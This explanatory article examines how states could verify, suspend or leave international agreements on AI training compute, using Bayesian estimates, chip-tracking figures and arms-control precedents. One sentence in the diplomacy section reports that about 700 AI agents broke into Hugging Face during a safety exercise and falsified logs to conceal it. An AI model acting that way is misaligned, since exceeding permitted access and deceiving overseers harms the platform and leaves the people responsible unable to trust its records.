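# When an AI Compute or Transparency Agreement Cannot Be Verified Well Enough: Investigating, Suspending or Leaving

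## What an AI compute or transparency agreement is, and what leaving one means

An AI compute agreement is a deal between states about the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Developers train a modern AI model by running a vast number of calculations over data on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations it takes. Some compute agreements would limit the size of training runs or the number of chips a state may hold. Others would limit neither but require each state to declare large training runs and chip holdings. In a transparency agreement, the parties agree to tell each other about their research, the models they have built, or incidents in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

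The two kinds of agreement overlap, since a duty to declare is also a duty to disclose, but they differ in what a cheat would have to hide. A large secret training run needs chips, a building and a great deal of electricity, whereas hiding a research result or an incident may need only a few people to keep quiet, which leaves the other side much less to look for. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, accordingly treats the monitoring of training compute as the most straightforward kind of verifiable limit.

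### Where diplomacy stands

No binding AI compute or transparency agreement appears to be in force. The nearest thing is a set of understandings between the United States and China. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

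That channel could grow into a small transparency agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that each government would first need a domestic system that makes AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Until the governments agree on a threshold, the channel only gives them a way to talk, and one that stayed silent about an incident would break no stated rule.

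The November meetings added little that anyone could check. Before them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would hold back American innovation, but found no detail on what the guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reported that when Trump was asked in Shenzhen what minimal safeguards would mean, he said that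 he and Xi did not discuss definitions.

Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (the Trump administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

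*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date both sides had agreed on for the formal exchange between officials. Whether they met that day, and what came of it, remains unconfirmed.

The published accounts describe no limit on compute and no way of checking one. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That is one analyst's forecast, and Trump's turn towards guardrails suggests that positions can change quickly. But since there is no verification yet for a state to lose confidence in, evidence on how governments behave when verification fails has to come from older arms control treaties, and evidence on AI agreements has to come from proposals.

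### Two proposals

The most fully drafted proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and a US-China Executive Council would be in charge. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

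The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a second proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Its provisions for a breakdown of the arrangement become important once a state has left.

### A two-state example

The problem of leaving is easier to see in a less ambitious agreement. Daley describes a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and may carry it out only if the other side can monitor it. He does not specify the amount. Suppose that two rival states, State A and State B, sign this agreement with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that State A is trying to judge whether State B complies.

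Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. Nvidia's H100, the chip that commonly serves as a unit of computing capacity, peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic usual for training. If a run achieves 40% of that peak in practice, a run at the threshold takes

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days, and one of 10,000 in a little over nine months. State B can therefore hide a smaller cluster if it accepts a longer run, but a longer run also gives State A more time to find it. The threshold sits high. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 25 times below the line and four times above the level at which their own draft would ban training altogether.

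Neither state in the example gives up any capability. Each may train models as large as it likes, as long as the other knows. In return, each gets warning of the other's training runs. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprise less damaging. The timing of the declaration therefore matters. If State A learns of a run only after State B has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

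Daley thinks two rivals could plausibly want this bargain when both expect development to continue, neither believes that a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs what a state could gain by concealment. If a large enough lead is decisive, the leading state has little reason to give warning of anything. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that the first set of conditions holds, and the example rests on the same assumption.

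### What the parties watch, and who does the watching

State A's evidence starts with the chips. They are expensive and specialised, frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies carry out the critical steps in the supply chain. State A can therefore estimate how many chips State B has made or imported and compare that with how many it has declared. A gap suggests undeclared compute, which is chips that State B holds or uses outside its declared sites. Scher and colleagues propose narrowing the gap with mandatory reporting, supply chain tracking, data on power consumption and tips from whistleblowers.

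At the declared sites, the data centres that State B has reported and opened to monitoring, monitors move from counting chips to finding out what the chips are doing. Daley lists what a monitor might ask about: how the chips are interconnected, how heavily the operator uses them, what passes over the network, and the training workload. In his scheme, national law would also require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of use.

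State A gathers part of this evidence alone, through national technical means such as satellites and signals intelligence, which need nobody's permission. These are good at finding large buildings and power lines but poor at distinguishing a forbidden training run from a permitted one inside the same building, so State A depends on access for that. In Daley's version, a jointly governed technical secretariat receives the records, checks them against chip inventories, and asks for managed access (a visit with agreed limits on what the visitors may see) when it finds a discrepancy. An agreement might also provide for challenge inspections, which let the suspicious party choose the site and arrive at short notice.

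The third possibility is to use devices at the site. Chips or attached hardware could produce cryptographic evidence of how an operator has used them without exposing the training process. Nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. Daley himself calls it conjecture that monitoring frontier compute could show whether an opposing state is complying without revealing the surrounding secrets.

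The data an inspector needs to confirm that a run stayed below the threshold may also reveal how fast State B could mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national security work. State B can therefore have honest reasons for wanting to share less.

### Proven, suspected, or impossible to tell

State A may come to distrust the agreement in quite different circumstances.

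In the simplest case it has proof, because its inspectors find, in the records of a declared site, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP that State B never declared. The two governments may argue about the run's importance or about who authorised it, but the records show that it took place. Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, and such rules work best in cases like this.

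More often, State A would have only a suspicion. For example, a satellite might show a new high-voltage line running to a windowless complex that State B has not declared. The complex may hold AI chips, ordinary servers or a factory. State A at least knows what to ask and where to visit, and a good answer could settle the matter.

The hardest case is when State A can no longer tell whether State B is complying, even though nothing has raised an alarm. State B, worried about espionage and acting within its rights, may have cut back the data that leaves its sites. Or engineers may have found a way to fool the monitoring devices, or developers may have learned to spread one large run across many small clusters. State A sees the same monitoring results as the year before, but a system that would once have caught nearly any large secret run might now miss half of them, so the lack of an alarm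 is much weaker evidence that there is no secret run.

This loss of the ability to tell is the central problem because remedies for violations are poorly suited to it. Treaty law calls a serious violation a material breach, which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. State A cannot show that either has happened. State B may be innocent, and may have lost the ability to monitor State A's activities in the same way. Yet if State B is training in secret, the danger to State A is as great as if a satellite had photographed the site, and State A has no obvious place to send an inspector.

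A violation and a loss of the ability to verify can overlap. If State B blocks data that the agreement guarantees, the obstruction is itself a proven violation, whether or not State B is hiding anything else. The loss is purely one of ability when everyone has followed the rules, but those rules no longer let the parties learn what they once could.

### From investigation to withdrawal

State A has four broad responses, in rising order of severity:

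1. It can *investigate*: ask for an explanation, request more data or visits, or call a challenge inspection if the agreement allows one. Every obligation stays in force.
2. It can *suspend in part*, halting some obligations for a time and keeping the rest. State A might stop announcing its own runs in advance, for example, but go on letting inspectors count its chips.
3. It can *suspend in full*, halting all its obligations while the agreement continues to exist, so that both sides can resume without negotiating a new one.
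4. It can *withdraw*, which is a lawful and lasting departure, usually after a period of notice.

A party can also apply pressure alongside these steps. Daley suggests graduated consequences that include enhanced inspection, which belongs with the first response, and suspension of reciprocal market access, which penalizes misconduct without affecting the monitoring. Keeping the monitoring intact has some value to State A, because if it closes its own sites to State B's inspectors, it can hardly expect State B to keep its sites open, and it may end up knowing less than it did before.

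"Exit" here means leaving, by withdrawal or by a suspension that never ends, because a party doubts compliance or can no longer verify it. It does not cover relaxing limits because AI has become safe enough to do without them. For example, the halt in the MIRI draft is to last until developers can build superintelligence safely. Parties that reached that point together would have completed the agreement.

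It also does not cover a state that leaves because it now thinks a lead in the AI race would be decisive. In practice, that motive will be hard to separate from the others. A government that wants to leave for strategic reasons has a strong incentive to claim that it can no longer verify the other side's compliance, and the claim will be partly true if verification really has weakened.

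## How verification confidence is estimated and what lowers it

State A's claim that it can no longer verify the agreement is easier to judge if someone puts numbers on it. The calculation starts from a prior, p, which is the probability of cheating that State A would have given before it saw the latest monitoring results. It also needs the detection probability, d, the chance that the verification system raises an alarm if a violation of a stated size is taking place. Finally it needs the false-alarm rate, f, the chance of an alarm when no violation is taking place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

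probability of cheating after an alarm = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

probability of cheating after silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10%, d is 80% and f is 5%. These figures and the variations on them below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI agreement. In 1,000 situations like this one, State B would be cheating in 100, and the system would raise an alarm in 80 of those. It would also raise an alarm in 45 of the 900 situations where State B was honest. So 80 of the 125 alarms would be genuine, and an alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 64%. In the other 875 situations, the system raises no alarm. State B is cheating in 20 of them, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability from 10% to 2.3%.

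If d falls to 30%, silence lowers the probability only to 7.6%, which is not much below State A's starting estimate. In this case, State A sees the same monitoring results as the year before but can conclude much less from them.

| Prior (p) | Detection (d) | False alarms (f) | Cheating, after an alarm | Cheating, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 7.6% |
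| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% | 0.2% |

The last row keeps the original monitoring system but makes State A more trusting. An alarm now implies only a 14% chance of cheating, because State A expects honest behaviour to be so much more common that false alarms would outnumber genuine ones by about six to one. Two governments with different levels of trust can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same alarm without either making a mistake.

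The prior, p, is the least certain of the three numbers. Engineers can estimate d and f by staging mock violations against the equipment, but p comes from intelligence and political judgement. p also depends on d. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper on MIRI's website, starts from a simple model of deterrence, in which a state refrains from cheating when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If State B knows that monitoring has weakened, cheating becomes more attractive and State A should raise its prior. With p at 20% and d at 30%, the probability of cheating is still 16% when the system raises no alarm, which is higher than State A's prior when the system worked well.

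Repeated years without an alarm also lower the estimated probability that State B is cheating. If State B is either cheating throughout or not at all, and each year's monitoring is an independent test, three years without an alarm reduce that probability from 10% to 0.1% at d = 80%, but only to 4.3% at d = 30%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because whatever makes the system miss cheating in one year will probably make it miss cheating in the next, and then the later years add little evidence.

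### Three tasks, and why the weakest matters most

A single value of d is a summary of several different jobs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, separate them. For the agreement between State A and State B, three matter:

- *Are declared uses reported truthfully?* State B may say that a cluster trained a small model when it trained a large one.
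- *Are declared sites fully accounted for?* Chips that State B has opened to monitoring may also do work that appears in no declaration.
- *Do undeclared sites exist?* State B may hold a large stock of chips that the monitors have never seen.

Baker and colleagues add a fourth task, checking that truthfully declared work also obeys the rules, for instance that a model passed a required safety test. The two-state example has no such rule, so little remains to check once State A knows that the declarations are true. An agreement that limited what models can do would require this as a separate check.

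State B has to get past only one of these checks. Suppose State A would catch a false report 95% of the time, unexplained work at a declared site 90% of the time, and an undeclared site 30% of the time. A careful State B would cheat by building an undeclared site, so the whole system has about a 30% chance of catching it. Better instruments at the declared sites would not raise that chance.

Baker and colleagues note that this rule assumes State B chooses its route only by the chance of getting caught. If an undeclared site were extremely expensive or slow to build, State B might accept a riskier route. They add that the rule ignores the possibility of splitting a violation across several places, which could make detection more or less likely. Suppose State A has a 30% chance of finding an undivided violation. If the violation is split in half and State A has an independent 10% chance of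 finding each half, it finds at least one 19% of the time. If the independent chance for each half is still 30%, it finds at least one 51% of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against splitting, such as setting the threshold for each task at half the threshold for the whole agreement.

The rule also assumes that State B knows where the weak point is. If State B has to guess, State A's chance of detecting a violation is higher than the minimum, so State A has a reason to keep its own estimates secret.

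False-alarm rates, by contrast, roughly add up across the three tasks, because an alarm from any one of them counts as an alarm for the whole system. If each task has a false-alarm rate of 2% and the errors are independent, the system's rate is 5.9%. Adding an instrument to a task that State A already performs well can therefore make verification worse, because it adds false alarms without raising the system's overall detection probability.

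Using more than one independent method for the weakest verification task raises confidence. Two methods that each catch a violation half the time catch it 75% of the time together, provided that they do not fail for the same reason. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover all the tasks: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They judge that a determined state could probably get round the chip features and the external devices until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people a violation would involve and how loyal those people are.

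That last point matters especially for transparency agreements, because a few people can conceal an incident or a research result. With d at 10%, silence lowers the probability of concealment only from 10% to 9.5%.

### Finding the undeclared chips

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how well a search for undeclared compute would work. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would locate all existing chips and move them to jointly monitored data centres. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the project, the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The reasoning is that most of the chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

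Whether the 98.5% is a share of the world's compute or of China's makes a large difference. The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States also carried out its side competently. The forecasters give this range an 80% chance of containing the true value. But *Introducing Plan A* applies this estimate to China alone and concludes that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored sites. If China held a tenth of the world's compute, a hidden stock equal to 1.5% of the world total would be 15% of China's chips, and the monitored share would be 85%.

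The supplement's range also covers what China could take without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence, so American analysts might strongly suspect some of it. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Customer records are the less reliable of the two sources of evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

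China could declare smuggled chips under a future agreement, but State A would still need an independent count to compare with the declarations. The gap between the low and high estimates here is about two thirds of the whole estimated stock, so State A could not show from the records alone that it had found 98.5% of the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches a similar conclusion from the wide variation in its own estimate, and argues that the US government needs insight into cloud companies' operations, including a requirement that they know who their customers are. Large buildings remain visible however the chips got there, so the uncertainty matters most for chips in smaller facilities.

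Even a constant 98.5% would become less reassuring as the world builds more chips, because the missing 1.5% would amount to more chips. Suppose State A decides it can tolerate at most 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents, enough to finish the threshold run in 29 days.

| Total compute to account for (H100-equivalents) | Missed if State A locates 98.5% | Share State A must locate to miss no more than 100,000 |
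|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 30,000 | 95% |
| 20 million | 300,000 | 99.5% |
| 200 million | 3 million | 99.95% |

The top row is close to Epoch AI's implied total for China at the end of 2025, and the bottom row is the world total that Plan A's scenario assumes for the start of 2029. State A could lose confidence even if it did its job equally well every year.

More efficient algorithms also make verification harder. If developers can train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, the hidden stock that State A can tolerate falls to 10,000, and the required share in the middle row rises from 99.5% to 99.95%. Some training runs that the agreement was meant to catch would also fall below its FLOP threshold. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to prevent a given amount of computing, or a given capability, indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor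 the frontier while governments prepare defences. They also mention limits on chip manufacturing as a costly way to gain time. *Introducing Plan A* likewise treats the steady improvement of chips and algorithms as a reason to finish the agreement's work within a few decades.

Spreading training over many places would also weaken the search, because there would be no large building to find. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The post also cites a Plan A estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could enlist in secret. This argument works well for phones but less well for a modest number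 of sites that each hold thousands of AI chips, where the obstacle is the slow exchange of data between sites. Researchers have had some success in reducing the amount of data exchanged, but there is little evidence of how well their methods work at frontier scale. State A would have to revise its detection probability as that evidence came in.

### Refused access and distrusted equipment

State A depends on State B's cooperation at the declared sites. If State B refuses, State A loses evidence it would have had, which lowers d from then on. The refusal is also evidence in itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has also broken the substantive rules.

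A refused request is weaker evidence of cheating if an honest state would often refuse it too. Suppose a cheating State B would refuse a given request 60% of the time and an honest one, worried about espionage, 30% of the time. A refusal then raises State A's estimate of the probability of cheating from 10% to 18%. If an honest state would refuse only 3% of the time, the estimate rises to 69%. State A therefore learns more from requests that an honest state could easily grant. Military sites are likely to be the worst case. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. He also thinks that research and policy changes made now could reduce the costs and security concerns that hinder verification.

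Equipment failures can lower confidence even when no one has acted in bad faith. If a camera stops recording for a week, inspectors no longer know that the chips in the room are the ones they counted, so they have to count again. Distrust is harder to repair because each side has its own reason for it. State A fears that State B has tampered with the monitoring device, while State B fears that the device is spying on it.

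The UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic, using chips with Confidential Computing, a feature meant to let one party run agreed tests on another's data without seeing the data. But the institute and Anthropic are not rival states, and Baker and colleagues see reasons to expect that attackers could break current versions of the feature. *A system overview* is more pessimistic about any complex chip that two rivals would both have to trust. It reports that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The paper proposes that each side use its own devices and compare the outputs, with both sides inspecting only the simple optical parts that control where the data goes.

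Discovering a flaw in verification also weakens the evidence from past years. Suppose State A has had three quiet years and, believing that d was 80%, put the probability of cheating at 0.1%. Its engineers then find a weakness that has existed from the start and show that d was only 30%. State A should now put the probability at 4.3%, about forty times higher, even though it has learned nothing new about what State B did.

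### When a replayed computation raises a flag

Several recent proposals for monitoring declared sites rely on replay, which means rerunning a recorded computation and checking that it gives the same result. *A system overview* describes a version in which devices on the network record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. State B keeps the data, and State A receives only a short cryptographic fingerprint of each piece, so State B cannot later alter the data without State A noticing. State A then picks random samples, and a secure facility inside State B's data centre replays them.

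Sampling makes it practical to check a site's records. If 0.1% of the records are false and a check always exposes a false one, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however many computations the site has performed. With 300 checks, the chance is only 26%.

The same arithmetic applies to innocent errors. Suppose one honest computation in 10,000 fails to match because of a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software. With 3,000 checks a day, State A would see at least one mismatch on about 26% of days even if State B never cheated. The error rate is invented, but the example shows why a single mismatch cannot count as proof. *A system overview* warns that the agreement will soon collapse if State A treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that the deterrent weakens if State B knows it can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. It proposes that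 the parties test the system beforehand to learn what its typical false positives look like, and agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either error or malice. It leaves the political side of such an investigation for later work.

Plan A's verification scheme is supposed to let State B run finished models for users at a monitored site while ruling out secret training there. In a discussion of the scheme in the summer of 2026, a critic raised a further problem, which is that a successful replay would not rule out training. If State B records a training computation faithfully, the replay will match. State A would also have to examine the program and decide whether it was training, and a well-known theorem in computer science rules out a method that sorts every possible program correctly. State A would therefore have to restrict the kinds of program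 that State B may run, or accept some false alarms.

One of the people behind the scheme replied that it already contains such a restriction, since State B could run only code and models from a list approved in advance. Checking a program against a list is easy, and a mismatch is easier to interpret because it shows that the site has departed from something specific State B agreed to. Other researchers have proposed a test that does not require reading the program. Each output would have to be reproducible from a fixed copy of the model with only a small amount of input and computing. One of these researchers estimates that a large training run would exceed those limits by a factor of at least a million. The critic found this promising but had not yet determined whether it works.

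The approved list seems the better option for the near term, but someone has to judge every new model before it joins the list, and State B has to submit each change to its software for approval. A flag shows only that a computation did not match its record or was not on the list. State A would still need to find out whether the cause was a faulty chip, an engineer who skipped the paperwork, or a secret training run.

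### From separate clues to a conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long experience of reaching judgements from incomplete evidence, through a process it calls State evaluation. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency combines a state's own declarations, data its inspectors collect in the field, and other information such as news reports, scientific papers and what states volunteer about each other. Analysts check these sources against each other for inconsistencies and draw a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

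Part of the work is bookkeeping. A nuclear facility reports the type, quantity, form and location of each item of its material, and any changes since the last report. The agency compares this list with its inspectors' measurements to see whether anything is missing. Krawec's equivalent for AI is a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now because it needs a central authority that can demand the data. An agreement with a technical secretariat, such as the one Daley proposes, would provide that authority.

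A database of public information would be much easier to set up. The IAEA's system automatically collects articles and other material, refreshes twice a day, and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts responsible for particular countries then confirm or discard the entries. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI from research papers, company announcements and shipping data without any government's consent, although its coverage would be incomplete.

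AI verification could most usefully borrow the habit of comparing sources, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a suspicious power line is three times as likely if State B is cheating as if it is honest, and the same is true of a gap in the chip records. Either clue alone raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 25%. Together they raise it to 50%, provided they are independent. If both come from the same informant, or if an analyst looked for the gap only in records connected with the power line, combining them this way partly counts the same evidence twice.

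Annual reviews would work less well for AI. A large cluster could start and finish the threshold run between two reviews, so an AI secretariat would have to update its conclusions far more often. It would also have less physical evidence than the IAEA, many of whose tools measure nuclear material directly. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot tell from the count what the chips have computed.

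## How much confidence is enough

Suppose State A's analysts put the probability that State B is cheating at 5%. Whether State A can accept that risk depends on what State B would gain and how soon State A would find out. A hidden training run just over the agreement's compute threshold may change very little, while a much larger one could put State B years ahead. Even a system that catches every violation is of limited use if it detects them only after State B has the model.

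### The standards from arms control

American governments argued for decades about how much confidence is enough. In the 1970s, officials asked for "adequate" verification of the SALT agreements on strategic nuclear weapons. The Carter administration took this to mean that the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, early enough to mount a sufficient response. The Reagan administration preferred "effective" verification, which sounded more demanding but was defined in a very similar way by Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, when the Senate was considering the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1988. Nitze said that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and deny the other side the benefit.

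Nitze's test allows small violations to go undetected. In 1992 James Baker, then secretary of state, added that verification of the START treaty on strategic weapons should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. A compute agreement would need a similar requirement to deal with violations split into smaller ones.

The test doesn't specify how large a violation has to be to count as significant, or how much time is enough. For nuclear material, the IAEA has set figures for both. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its timeliness goals are the target times for inspectors to detect the diversion of that amount. These are traditionally one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched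 uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched or natural uranium, which needs much more processing.

These goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. But the agency estimates that a state that already held plutonium metal would need only seven to ten days, so it could finish well within the one-month goal.

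A "significant quantity" of compute would need a different kind of unit from plutonium, because chips can be reused as soon as a run ends, while a bomb uses up its plutonium. A small stock of chips can also do the work of a large one if it has more time, so the natural unit is the chip-day. A run at the two-state threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, and 500,000 hidden chips could repeat it 63 times a year.

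### Warning time for a threshold run

Warning time is the time between detecting a violation and the moment the violator gains its benefit. Nitze's test then becomes a condition:

warning time ≥ time to decide + time to respond

Nobody has agreed on these times for AI, so suppose that State A needs a week to get inspectors to a site and examine its records, a week to decide on a response, and a week to carry it out. That is 21 days, which is fast for a government. Suppose also that State B gains its benefit on the day the run ends. An alarm is then useful only if it comes at least 21 days before the run ends. The table again assumes 10^15 FLOP per second per chip at 40% utilisation.

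| Chips | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Last useful alarm | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Last useful alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 3 weeks before the end | 29 days | day 8 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | day 268 | 2.9 days | none |
| 100,000 | 29 days | day 8 | 7 hours | none |
| 500,000 | 5.8 days | none | 1.4 hours | none |

At the 10^26 threshold, State A has plenty of time to catch a run on 10,000 chips. On 100,000 chips it has about a week, and on 500,000 chips even an alarm in the first minute would come too late.

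The training times also depend on arithmetic precision. Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which for the H100 is about twice its 16-bit speed. If State B could train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, every run in the table would take about half as long. The run on 100,000 chips would then finish in about two weeks, too soon for an alarm to be useful.

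The detection probability therefore needs a deadline. Suppose State A's monitoring has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm each week of a secret run. Over the 38 full weeks available for the 10,000-chip run, it has a 98% chance of raising one in time. For the 100,000-chip run, which leaves only one full week, the chance is 10%. An estimate of d that counts late alarms as successes would make the system look much better than it is.

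The table assumes that State B benefits as soon as training ends, but State B would first have to test the model and put it to use, for instance in its military or laboratories. If that took 90 days, an alarm two weeks after the start of even the shortest run would leave State A 82 days before State B benefited. State A could use that time to strengthen its defences or train its own model, but it could no longer prevent State B from having the model, because copies are easy to hide. How much warning State A needs therefore depends on how it plans to respond. Daley wants the alarm to come before the model is copied, and concludes that an agreement needs continuous evidence from the chips during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

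The other assumption is that the time available for detection starts with the run. For an undeclared site, it should start when State B begins diverting chips and building somewhere to put them. If construction takes a year, State A has that extra year to find the site, and a fairly slow search could still give useful warning. At a declared site, State B could switch 500,000 chips from permitted work to a secret run overnight, so monitoring there needs to detect the switch within hours. An agreement could sensibly set different detection deadlines for the two kinds of site, much as the IAEA does for different nuclear materials.

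### The lower threshold in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which takes a hundredth as much computing. As the right-hand side of the table shows, a run of that size takes less than three days on 10,000 chips, and State A can meet the 21-day deadline only if State B has fewer than about 1,400 chips to use. The draft also requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP, a threshold a single chip can reach in 289 days.

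Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider it far worse to set the threshold too high than too low. The drawback is that inspectors would almost never catch a run in progress and stop it by diplomatic means. Warning would have to come earlier, from chips missing from the inventory, which is why so much of the draft deals with locating and tracking chips.

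A low threshold also weakens the argument in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that secret training on ordinary devices would take too many of them. If a frontier run took 10^27 FLOP, a run at MIRI's limit would be a thousandth of the size. If the number of devices scales in proportion, that run would need only 0.005–0.01% of the world's phones and computers, instead of 5–10%. The largest successful decentralised run would also have been right at MIRI's limit.

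### How much hidden compute Plan A can tolerate

The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows for some chips staying hidden and estimates how long they would take to become dangerous. In one branch of the scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a maximal covert effort would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

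Several different percentages circulate for the hidden stock, and they do not all measure the same thing:

- About 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader. This describes where chips are, and says nothing about how many a government would try to hide.
- The 98.5% of chips that investigators are supposed to locate leaves 1.5% missing, which is close to the *top* of the forecasters' range for diversion, 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute.
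- The forecasters' median for a competent Chinese diversion is about 0.5% of world compute, so their central estimate would leave 99.5% accounted for.
- The 500,000 chips in the scenario are 0.25% of the world's 200 million, or half the median share.

Discussion of the plan has also produced a median diversion of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the project. That would be 0.75% of the world's chips if there were 200 million by the time of the deal, or 0.5% if there were 300 million, so the figures are broadly compatible. If China held a tenth of the 300 million, the median diversion would be 5% of its own chips.

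Every one of these stocks would be far too large for the two-state agreement. State B would finish the threshold run in under six days with 500,000 chips, and in two days with 1.5 million. Plan A can tolerate them because it defines a significant violation as gaining a lasting, decisive lead, which a project with a quarter of a percent of the world's chips would build up slowly. The warning time is therefore years, and even slow methods of detection have a chance to work. The forecasters expect better lie detectors and monitoring technology to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

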